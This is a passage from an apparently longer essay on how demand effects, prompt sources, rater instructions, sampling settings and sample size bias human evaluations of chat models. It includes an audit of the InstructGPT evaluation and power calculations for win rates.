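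Of the 200 men in this experiment, 103 preferred the interviewer's video, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. That is a win rate of 72% without ties, or 66% with ties split evenly. InstructGPT's win rate over the SFT model was 73.4%. A cue alone can therefore produce a win rate of about that size between two identical products, although the similarity is no evidence that InstructGPT won because of such a bias.

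In the second experiment, the researchers made one video visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. Each row of the table covers 50 men.

| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the poor video | Preferred the good video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, no link to either video | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, poor video linked to local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
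| Drivers, poor video linked to foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students, no link to either video | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, poor video linked to foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

Dell and colleagues interpret this as a demand effect. Their interpretation fits the drivers' stronger response to the foreign interviewer, who worked through a translator and probably had higher status in their eyes. But the drivers may also have assumed that a foreign computer scientist's player really was better. That would be an expectation effect, which this design cannot distinguish from a demand effect.

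The students are more comparable to people who rate chat models, because they resembled the interviewers in education and status. When the two videos were identical, 49 students preferred the interviewer's and 25 preferred the other, a win rate of 66% excluding ties. When one video was obviously better, most students chose it whatever the interviewer said. The bias therefore seems likely to matter most when two models are close in quality.

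A label can shift preferences even when nobody present claims to have made the product. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. Both versions in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version. Participants also rated the chatbot they said they preferred up to 11.6% higher, but this difference follows their preferences, so it is less direct evidence that the label itself raised chatbot ratings. Participants may also have guessed that the researchers hoped the new version would win.

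### One model, three descriptions

The most detailed evidence on chat models comes from Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Beforehand, each person saw a page introducing a model from the same family, which gave its name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity.

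The researchers varied the real model and the description independently. A third of participants saw an accurate description ("matched"), a third saw that of a better model ("oversold") and a third saw that of a worse one ("undersold"). Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing to an employer about a sales job and inventing funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after these tasks. The ratings before use were:

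| Description | Useful and easy to use (1–5) | Intelligent (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The oversold and undersold groups differed significantly on both measures, by 0.43 standard deviations on usefulness and 0.66 on intelligence. Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. The undersold group's average was 0.54 points below the matched group's, while the oversold group's was only 0.13 points above it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If this pattern holds elsewhere, calling the first model "old" may distort a before-and-after comparison more than calling the second one "new".

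According to the paper, the first survey came before the page that described the model. If so, the description could not have caused the differences in the table. This is probably a slip in the wording, since the researchers treat these scores throughout as a response to the description.

After the three tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen and the oversold group's had fallen. Ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. They do not give each group's average after use or test whether the remaining gap could be due to chance, so it is hard to say how much of the effect remained. They also draw the broader conclusion that users' evaluations measure expectations at least as much as the model. Supporting it would require comparing how much the description and the real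 model each moved the final ratings, and they do not report that comparison.

GPT-5 scored people's finished work without being shown the descriptions they had read of the model. Moving up one model tier, for example from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. A description one step more favorable, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, was associated with an increase of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The standard error implied by the reported p-value gives a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.39, so the description could still have a moderate effect on quality.

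Changes in how useful and intelligent people found the model were also unrelated to the quality of their work (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, respectively). These changes were related to whether the model had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and whether people had become more confident in working with it (0.47 and 0.36). Noisy scoring may partly explain why no link with quality appeared. GPT-5's scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human raters' scores, although the human raters agreed with one another no better.

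The description also changed how people used the model. On the acronym task, oversold participants sent more and shorter messages, while undersold participants wrote longer ones and built more on the model's replies. When raters hold their own conversations with a model, a label can affect the answers they get as well as how they judge them. Showing all raters the same saved answers prevents the label from affecting the answers.

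### Whether leaderboards share the problem

Morabito and colleagues' experiment does not show that the votes behind public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena partly measure how well developers have managed expectations, although they draw that conclusion. Their participants believed they knew which model they were using and gave overall impressions of it after a whole session. On Arena the models are anonymous, so a voter who expects GPT-5 to be brilliant can give it extra credit only if they can tell which answer it wrote. High expectations of chatbots in general might lead voters to reject both answers more often, but they give neither model an advantage.

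The inference could still hold if voters often recognise the models. Morabito and colleagues acknowledge that anonymity works only when users cannot tell from the output which model wrote it, but they did not measure how often users can. Their results apply more directly to evaluations that show the model's name, such as a customer survey after a product launch. If satisfaction rises after a company announces an improved model, the announcement may account for some of the rise.

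### Why survey experiments find so little

Research on online surveys suggests that demand effects are usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, the expected effects were no larger among respondents who knew the hypothesis. This held even when respondents could easily have helped the researchers. In one design, they chose between two news items, and those who knew that the researchers expected them to favour outlets friendly to their own party were no more likely to do so.

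The researchers offered some respondents an extra $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the bonus increased one of the effects under study by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It made no detectable difference in samples from a commercial survey company, whose respondents seemed less attentive.

Inattention may explain part of the overall result. Without any hint, about a third of respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list. In the first two surveys, telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 points, so many apparently did not take it in. Contractors who read model answers for a living are probably more attentive. If their future work depends on the client's approval, their position also resembles the bonus condition more than the ordinary one. The reassuring results therefore apply best to anonymous raters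 with no stake in the outcome.

Later studies, mostly of economic games and surveys, broadly agree with Mummolo and Peterson. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) gave strong and opposite hints to the two sides of four classic comparisons, but could not eliminate or reverse any of the effects in a laboratory or online. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact of demand effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

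There is less evidence for studies that question the same people before and after a change, where the order itself is a cue to what the researcher expects. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston largely dismissed this concern in a 2021 paper, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that they based their conclusion on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced respondents.

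The contrast with the Bangalore interviews is unsurprising. The interviewer there told people the product was hers, and because the videos were identical, they had no other basis for choosing. People answering an online survey have nobody in particular to please. Model evaluations range between these situations, from anonymous votes on a website to small teams of raters who talk to the researchers every week.

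### Putting bounds on a demand effect

A developer can measure how much demand could matter in a particular evaluation by deliberately creating a demand effect in both directions, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) proposed in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. The researcher tells one random group that people who read these instructions should do more of something than they normally would, and tells another group that they should do less. If these open hints are stronger than any hidden ones in the study, the response people would give without demand lies between the two groups' averages.

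For two rounds of model ratings, the limits on the gain are

smallest gain = new model's score with the "low" hint − old model's score with the "high" hint

largest gain = new model's score with the "high" hint − old model's score with the "low" hint

Suppose the old model averages 4.0 with the low hint and 4.2 with the high one, and the new model averages 4.4 and 4.7. The gain is then between 4.4 − 4.2 = 0.2 and 4.7 − 4.0 = 0.7 points, so demand cannot explain all of it. If the new model had averaged 4.1 and 4.4, the limits would be −0.1 and 0.4, and demand alone could account for the apparent improvement. (Each average also has sampling error, which widens the range further.)

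de Quidt and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard tasks, mostly economic games, with about 19,000 participants. A mild hint ("we expect") separated the high and low groups by 0.13 standard deviations on average. A strong one ("you will do us a favor") separated them by 0.6. In a typing task, the mild hints put the effect of performance pay on effort between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations, while the strong hints gave a much wider range of 0.23 to 1.21. Pay increased effort even at the lowest of these figures.

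These results can be roughly converted into win rates. Near an even match, a single vote has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so 0.13 standard deviations is about 6.5 points and 0.6 is about 30. An effect of 6.5 points is small compared with InstructGPT's preference margin of 23.4 points but larger than a margin of three or four. People may respond differently when they judge chat answers than when they play economic games.

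The method works only if people follow the hints, or at least do not defy them. When de Quidt and colleagues gave the same people a task first without a strong hint and then with one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% did the opposite. The open hint must also be stronger than the hidden demand, which is a harder condition to meet in model evaluation. A sentence in the instructions may be weaker than months of feedback from the research team, and the limits would then be too narrow. The method also does not account for expectation effects. Raters who read that the team expects low scores may still believe that GPT-5 is better than GPT-3.5, and that belief could raise the new model's scores in both groups.

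### When hiding the model's name is not enough

The usual protection against both effects is blinding, or hiding from raters which model wrote each answer. It works only while raters cannot tell the models apart, but preference tuning often changes a model's style. After a few dozen comparisons, a rater may notice that one kind of answer is longer, uses more bold text or agrees with the user more often, and guess that it comes from the tuned model.

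The resulting bias depends on how often raters guess correctly and how much a guess affects their votes:

bias in win rate = (share of comparisons with a correct guess − share with a wrong guess) × shift in the vote

Suppose raters correctly guess which model is tuned in 40% of comparisons, guess wrongly in 10% and have no idea in the rest. If a guess shifts their votes by 16 percentage points, as the interviewer's claim did for the students in Bangalore, the tuned model gains (0.4 − 0.1) × 16 = 4.8 points. That is probably near the high end, since those students were comparing identical videos. If correct and wrong guesses are equally common, the bias is zero.

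This bias is difficult to detect from the votes alone. One rater may choose an answer with bold headings because they make it easier to read, and another because they show that it came from the new model. Both cast the same vote, although only the first is expressing a preference about the answer.

Asking raters afterwards which answers came from the tuned model is a useful but imperfect check. Raters might guess better than chance because they recognised the model's style, or because its answers were better and they assumed the tuned model would give better answers. Asking about pairs that other raters had judged equally good would help separate the two explanations.

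In a sequential design, raters who return for a second round can guess that they are seeing a later model, even if its name is hidden. Blinding also does little if raters learn in some other way what the team hopes to find. This is a particular risk when they are volunteers who may know the researchers, as in the human study for DPO. Feedback given before the evaluation can also influence raters. If it has taught labelers to agree with the researchers about what makes a good answer, they may favour the tuned model's style without knowing or caring which model they are rating.

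## Differences in prompts, instructions and settings, with the InstructGPT evaluation

Side-by-side rating cancels out a prompt's difficulty only if the prompt is equally hard for both models. If the prompt suits one model better, that advantage remains in the result. The instructions raters follow, the form in which they give their verdict and the settings under which each model writes its answers can create the same kind of advantage. Two careful teams could compare the same models and report quite different gains because they made different choices about these factors.

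### Prompts that suit one model

Prompts collected from a model's own users probably suit that model, because people learn what works and write accordingly. Users of the original GPT-3 often wrote the opening of a text for it to continue, while users of instruction-tuned models usually ask for what they want.

Suppose raters prefer a tuned model 80% of the time when the prompt is a direct request and 55% of the time when it is an unfinished text. The overall result depends on the mix:

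win rate = share of requests × 80% + share of unfinished texts × 55%

If nine tenths of the prompts are requests, the win rate is 77.5%. If one tenth are, it is 57.5%. Both figures are correct for their own prompts, so a win rate means little until we know where the prompts came from. In a sequential design, a change in the mix can also create a false gain. If requests rise from half of the prompts in January to nine tenths in June, the win rate rises by ten points although neither model has changed. (When crowdworkers write their own prompts in live chats, even the two models in one round may face different prompts.)

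### The criteria raters apply

Instructions to raters determine how much each quality of an answer counts. If a rater's verdict is a weighted sum of two qualities, then

gain = weight on helpfulness × gain in helpfulness + weight on truthfulness × gain in truthfulness

Suppose tuning makes answers 1.0 point more helpful and 0.2 points less truthful. Raters who give helpfulness 70% of the weight and truthfulness the rest see a gain of 0.64 points, while raters who give helpfulness only 10% see a loss of 0.08. Both groups are treating the models fairly, but they get different results because they weight the two qualities differently.

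Some projects don't set weights. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people in five countries chose between answers according to their own opinion, and contrasts this with "preference" data, which is often based on an external rubric. A win rate under a rubric measures how well answers meet the developer's criteria, which may differ from what people like. Raters still have a lot of discretion under a rubric, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that their feedback reflects both their underlying preferences and the interface that collects it.

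### Scoring answers or choosing between them

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether scoring answers and choosing between them lead to the same verdict. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers by Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, and, separately, choices between pairs of the same answers. They then inferred from the scores which answer in each pair was better. The table gives the result for 500 pairs that people judged, as percentages of all pairs.

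| | Chose neither | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored equally | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Scored answer 1 higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Scored answer 2 higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The formats produced the same result on only 40.6% of pairs, hence the paper's headline figure of about 60% disagreement. Most of that disagreement involves ties. One format produced a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs, and they produced opposite winners in 14.2%.

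Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, agreement between the two formats in the table is 63.1%. Changing the format therefore seems to have affected the verdicts about as much as changing the rater did.

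Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed the difference in raters by having the same 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers with both scores and choices, at different times and in a different order. A student's choice matched the preference implied by the same student's scores 60% of the time and contradicted it 12% of the time. The rest involved a tie in one format. Two students using the same format agreed slightly less often, 54% of the time with scores and 59% with choices. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure somewhat different things, but they did not test how often students would contradict themselves in an unchanged format. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their own choice only 68% of the time after three days, so changing the format may add little to the existing instability.

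For a before-and-after comparison, the effect on whole models matters more than the effect on single pairs. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. This method, best-of-64, uses preference data without changing the language model. People then compared the picked answers, and ordinary Alpaca answers, with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

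When people chose between answers, ordinary Alpaca won 33.9% of its comparisons. Using the reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, and using the one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. Both methods beat ordinary Alpaca in both formats, but which method looked better depended on the format. The apparent gain from the reward model trained on choices was less than half as large when people scored answers.

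The evidence for the reversal is not very strong. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead under scoring could easily be chance, and the 5.9-point lead under choosing is only about two standard errors. Bansal and colleagues did see the same pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge and with a different training method, which is some evidence that the effect is real. Their explanation is less certain because the paper's summary conflicts with its worked example. According to the summary, people scored dense answers higher but preferred accuracy when choosing. In the example, people chose an answer for its density but marked it down for density when scoring.

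It is also unclear whether raters should choose between answers or score them. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are of higher quality than scores. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), however, five experts judged the same Chinese paintings both ways and agreed with each other more when choosing, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. Choosing may also make raters easier to distract, though the evidence for this comes from AI judges and people may react differently. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), AI judges were supposed to assess only whether answers followed instructions. Adding an irrelevant feature such as assertiveness or flattery flipped their preference in about 35% of cases when they chose between answers and about 9% when they scored them.

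Developers can collect both scores and preferences. The annotators for Cohere's model Command A first score each answer from 1 to 5, then state a preference on a five-level scale from "much better" to "much worse". *Command A* (2025) reports that reducing those five levels to wins, ties and losses did not change the ranking of models. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on how finely annotators express a preference, but it doesn't test preferences against scores.

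### What each model receives besides the prompt

A developer may add a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before every conversation) or a few-shot prefix (some example questions and answers). Giving both models the same addition may not make the comparison fair, because one model may respond to it much more than the other.

The InstructGPT paper contains a clear example. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete sentences, some of them toxic, after three different instructions. An automatic classifier then scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1. These are the averages for the largest models:

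| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be maximally biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT is less toxic than GPT-3 when both models are instructed to be respectful, equally toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when both are instructed to be toxic. This makes sense, since InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions. A developer who tested only with the respectful instruction would report a safety gain that disappears without it.

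The effect also appears on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. After six example questions and answers, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers 69% of the time and GPT-3 did so 25% of the time. When the team added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, the figures were 32% and 24%, so a lead of 44 points shrank to 7. (These figures come from automatic grading, which the team acknowledges exaggerated the gains from RLHF.)

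Untuned models often gain a lot from good examples in the prompt, so a bare prompt is a weak baseline. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), the untuned Llama-2-70b scored slightly higher than Meta's RLHF version when given a few carefully written examples, 4.74 compared with 4.67. Mistral-7B with the same kind of prompt also beat its fine-tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44.

A similar debate continues over reasoning models, where reinforcement learning rewards correct answers rather than answers people prefer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that an untuned model nearly matched a trained one on familiar tasks when sampling favoured whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test with other models. The sampling method added 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points on one mathematics benchmark but left the trained models about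 5 to 14 points ahead on harder competition problems. The weak baseline therefore accounted for only part of the apparent gain from training.

#### Temperature and length limits

At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely words more often. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many next words a model effectively chooses among. Tuning, including training on example answers, cut this number by a factor of two to five. An untuned model therefore has many more ways to go wrong at a high temperature, so using a temperature of 1.0 for both models may favour the tuned one.

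Tuned models also differ in how well they tolerate high temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 for 13 models. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, mostly because they rambled until they reached the length limit or never stated an answer. The other seven lost at most 10 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, while Hermes-3, which another group tuned from the same base model, lost 19. Comparing these two at 1.3 would therefore partly measure their tolerance of an unusually high temperature. Rafailov and colleagues reduced this risk in their evaluation of DPO by testing at several temperatures.

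A shared length limit favours concise models. La Rosa allowed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer on the same test. Even at the ordinary temperature of 0.7, two wordy models hit the limit on 47% and 29% of questions, often in the middle of a coherent answer. Since preference tuning often makes answers longer, a tight limit could hide a gain by cutting off only the tuned model's answers. A generous limit can exaggerate a gain if the untuned model keeps generating text after it has answered the question.

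### Auditing InstructGPT: the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues disclosed enough about their evaluation for outsiders to check most of these choices, but later reports often disclose too little. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published accounts, found that Google's Gemini reports gave no figure for the amount of preference data and no specifics on how the company trained or screened its labelers.

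The main test set for InstructGPT contained 3,196 prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. Nearly all customer data came from people using early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, many of them unfinished texts such as "The name of the next Star Wars movie is". Labelers still preferred InstructGPT, and the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. The source of the prompts may have inflated InstructGPT's gain somewhat, but cannot explain the gain itself.

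The prompt source matters less for the comparison with the SFT model. Customers were writing for early InstructGPT models trained only on example answers, so their prompts should have suited the SFT model well.

Training data also confounds the comparison between InstructGPT and the SFT model, though less obviously. Customers wrote only 1,430 of the SFT model's 12,725 training prompts, and labelers wrote the rest. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. InstructGPT was thus trained on more than twenty times as many prompts of the kind used in the test. Some of its 73.4% win rate over the SFT model may come from this additional training rather than from the human preferences. The result still shows that OpenAI's RLHF procedure as a whole improved the model. It is weaker evidence that training on preferences improves a model more than training on example answers,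 because nobody trained an SFT model on an equal number of customer prompts.

The InstructGPT team chose a strong SFT baseline. They tried different learning rates and training lengths and kept the version that their reward model scored highest. That version trained for 16 passes over the example answers, while the model that RLHF started from trained for only two.

### A better prompt for GPT-3

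Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. When GPT-3 received a few-shot prefix that put it into an instruction-following mode, the figure fell to 71 ± 4% (ranges are 95% confidence intervals). The prefix thus cut InstructGPT's margin above 50% from 35 points to 21, removing two fifths of the apparent gain without any training.

Under the Elo formula, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a lead of about 301 points and 71% to a lead of about 156, so the prefix adds about 145 points to GPT-3's rating. GPT-3 with the prefix would then beat GPT-3 without it about 70% of the time, with a plausible range of 63% to 76%. By this estimate, the prefix improved GPT-3 about as much as RLHF improved the SFT model. The estimate is rough because the labelers' direct comparisons may not follow the Elo formula exactly.

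The 85% figure reflects both how much better InstructGPT's answers are and how often plain GPT-3 fails to treat the prompt as a request. Asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with more story-writing assignments. A customer who didn't know about prefixes would have got replies like this, so 85% is a fair estimate of the gain for them. The 71% figure is a better estimate for someone who knew how to prompt GPT-3 well.

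Even 71% may overstate InstructGPT's advantage, because a longer search for a prefix, or a different prefix for each type of task, might have narrowed the gap further. Two researchers each spent an hour experimenting and submitted their two best prefixes. The team used the one with the highest reward-model score on a separate set of prompts. Choosing by reward score was fair to GPT-3, because the reward model predicts labelers' preferences. The team left the prefixed GPT-3 out of the test on GPT-3 prompts, reasoning that customers had already designed those prompts to work well with GPT-3.

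The InstructGPT paper does not give the temperature for the answers that labelers rated. For the sample answers printed in the paper, the team used 1.0 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures. They note that this slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. If the rated answers from both models were generated at 1.0, a poor setting for GPT-3 would account for part of the gain. Length limits probably mattered less, because models could write up to about 1,000 tokens and the labelers' own example answers to customers' prompts averaged 88.

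### Different instructions in training and testing

Labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, but did the reverse in the final evaluations. The evaluation instructions still let them prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law.

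Labelers rated both GPT-3 and InstructGPT under the same final instructions, so the change in instructions does not by itself favour either model. It would have been a serious confound if they had rated GPT-3 under the old instructions and InstructGPT under the new ones. The change does mean that the team trained InstructGPT on one set of criteria and tested it on another. This probably made the test harder, and the gain might have been larger under the training criteria, although nobody measured this.

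Some of the final criteria suit InstructGPT. Under the instructions, "overly long or rambling answers" counted against helpfulness, and in borderline cases labelers were to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. GPT-3 was not meant to be an assistant. These criteria are reasonable for testing whether InstructGPT is a better assistant, but they would be a poor test of whether it is better at continuing a story.

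Labelers first scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to a prompt. The two methods produced largely the same results. Using separate groups of labelers for scoring and ranking would have been a stronger check, since a labeler who has just scored several answers may want the ranking to match.

### The labelers

About 40 contractors, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, produced the training data and the main ratings. They were selected partly for agreeing with the researchers about which content was sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. The researchers also answered labelers' questions in a shared chat room and, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gave feedback on specific examples. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this approach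 the "extension" model, in which annotators extend the designers' judgment instead of contributing an independent view. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

The held-out labelers came from the same two companies as the training labelers but took no screening test. They rated InstructGPT and GPT-3 much as the training labelers did, so neither the screening nor familiarity with the training task explains the result. In another check that supports this, the team divided the training labelers into five groups and repeatedly trained a reward model on four of them. The reward models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

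Training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and held-out labelers, who were not screened, 77.3 ± 1.3%. The held-out labelers may have agreed more because the two groups judged different answers, and pairs that differ greatly in quality are easier to agree on. Their higher agreement does not mean they were better judges. About a quarter of individual verdicts depended on who gave them, and most comparisons had only one labeler.

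Two groups can also produce the same overall result while disagreeing about many individual answers. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators reached opposite verdicts on 29.8% of the items they both judged but ranked six models in the same order. With ten models, disagreement of this size would change the order 86% of the time. The held-out labelers' results are therefore good evidence for a large difference between two models, such as InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, but would be weaker evidence for a small one.

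### The abandoned harm label

Early in the project, labelers marked whether each answer was "potentially harmful". The team dropped this label because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

OpenAI changed its harm measure partway through but reports no comparison of one model's old scores with another's new scores, which would have been a problem. The change limits what OpenAI can claim about safety. InstructGPT's answers were more often appropriate for a customer assistant, but OpenAI reported no significant improvement on sexual content, violent content or denigration, which were rare for both models. Labelers still had to consider likely harm when ranking answers in the final evaluation,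 which requires some of the same speculation, though this applied equally to both models.

### Which claims survive

Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 when the prompts came from GPT-3's own users, when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prefix, and when the labelers were unscreened. The remaining margin of 21 points is probably too large for an unfavourable temperature to explain. The size of the gain is less certain because it depends heavily on how well the user prompts GPT-3, so 85% should not serve as a general measure of what RLHF adds.

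The claim that RLHF improved on the SFT model also holds, subject to the reservation about training on customer prompts, because labelers compared the two models under the same instructions and the team had carefully tuned the SFT baseline.

The claim that InstructGPT is less toxic holds only when the prompt asks for respectful output. Even then, preference tuning may account for little of the reduction, since the SFT model's toxicity score was 0.199 and InstructGPT's was 0.196. Human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic, though this may be partly because its completions were very short or broken.

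All of these results describe a particular group of users in the early 2020s. More than 96% of the data were in English. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people connected to the company. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customers' requests, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks such as classification. OpenAI trained the models it released to customers on the same feedback but with a slightly different method, so they were not quite the same as the models in the paper.

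## Small samples and repeated raters, with the DPO human study

Even when a developer uses the same raters, prompts, instructions and settings for both models, chance can produce a misleading result. This is more likely when there are few judgments, or when many judgments come from only a few people. The DPO paper's human evaluation had both problems to some degree.

### The margin of error of a win rate

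Suppose raters make n independent judgments, with no ties, and the tuned model's true win rate is p. The observed win rate varies from one sample to the next, with

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed win rate. Near an even match, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4, so

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 0.5/√n ≈ 0.98/√n

The margin of error is 9.8 percentage points for 100 judgments, 4.9 for 400 and 3.1 for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many judgments.

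Someone planning a study needs a slightly different calculation, which gives the number of judgments that would reliably detect a gain of a given size. Let δ be the preference margin, the win rate minus one half. The usual test at the 5% level counts a result as significant if the observed win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To pass that threshold 90% of the time (a power of 90%), the true win rate must lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

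δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 1.28)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

| True win rate | Preference margin δ | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 73.4% (InstructGPT over the SFT model) | 0.234 | 48 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | about 1,050 |
| 53% | 0.03 | about 2,900 |
| 52% | 0.02 | about 6,600 |

A few hundred judgments are therefore more than enough to detect a gain as large as InstructGPT's, but nearly useless for detecting one of two or three points.

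### How often models are this close

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to Chatbot Arena. Of the 34 model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, 6 (17.6%) had preference margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 506 votes. In Lee's worked example, a pair with a margin of 0.06 needs about 731 votes, more than the roughly 500 that an Arena pair typically gets.

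Most of the pairs were much easier to separate. The median margin across all 34 was 0.321, for which 26 votes are enough. The 17.6% figure is also imprecise because it rests on so few pairs, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 34%. It may understate the problem for before-and-after comparisons, since Arena mostly pairs models from different developers, and two versions of one model are probably closer in quality.

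The formula counts only decisive votes. Ties were more common between closely matched models, with a median tie rate of 21.1% for pairs whose margin was 0.10 or less. At that rate, a developer who needs 731 decisive votes has to collect about 926 votes in total.

Lee suggests estimating the win margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. The figure of 731 judgments comes from a hypothetical pilot in which one model won 56% of 50 votes. But 50 votes have a margin of error of 14 points, so the true win rate could be 70%, which needs only 66 judgments, or below 50%. It seems safer to put the smallest gain worth detecting into the formula and treat the pilot as a rough check.

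The reported margins do not support Lee's further claim that curated question sets such as MT-Bench produce larger margins than the open-ended prompts on Arena. The median margin was 0.285 on MT-Bench and 0.321 on Arena, and the closest tenth of pairs were also closer on MT-Bench. The data better support a narrower claim, that results vary less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench. For pairs of models that appeared in both, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena.

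### Are 50 examples enough?

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, were much more optimistic, concluding that 50 articles are enough to tell which model people prefer. They hired annotators to rank summaries by FlanT5, StableLM and GPT-4 for 100 news articles from each of three sources, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from each set of 100. They found that samples of 50 always favoured the same model as the full set, while some samples of 25 did not.

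This agrees with the formula when preferences are clear. Fifty independent judgments give 90% power to detect a margin of √(2.63/50) ≈ 0.23 from 50%, and StableLM's overall win rate against GPT-4 on one source was 21%, a larger margin of 0.29.

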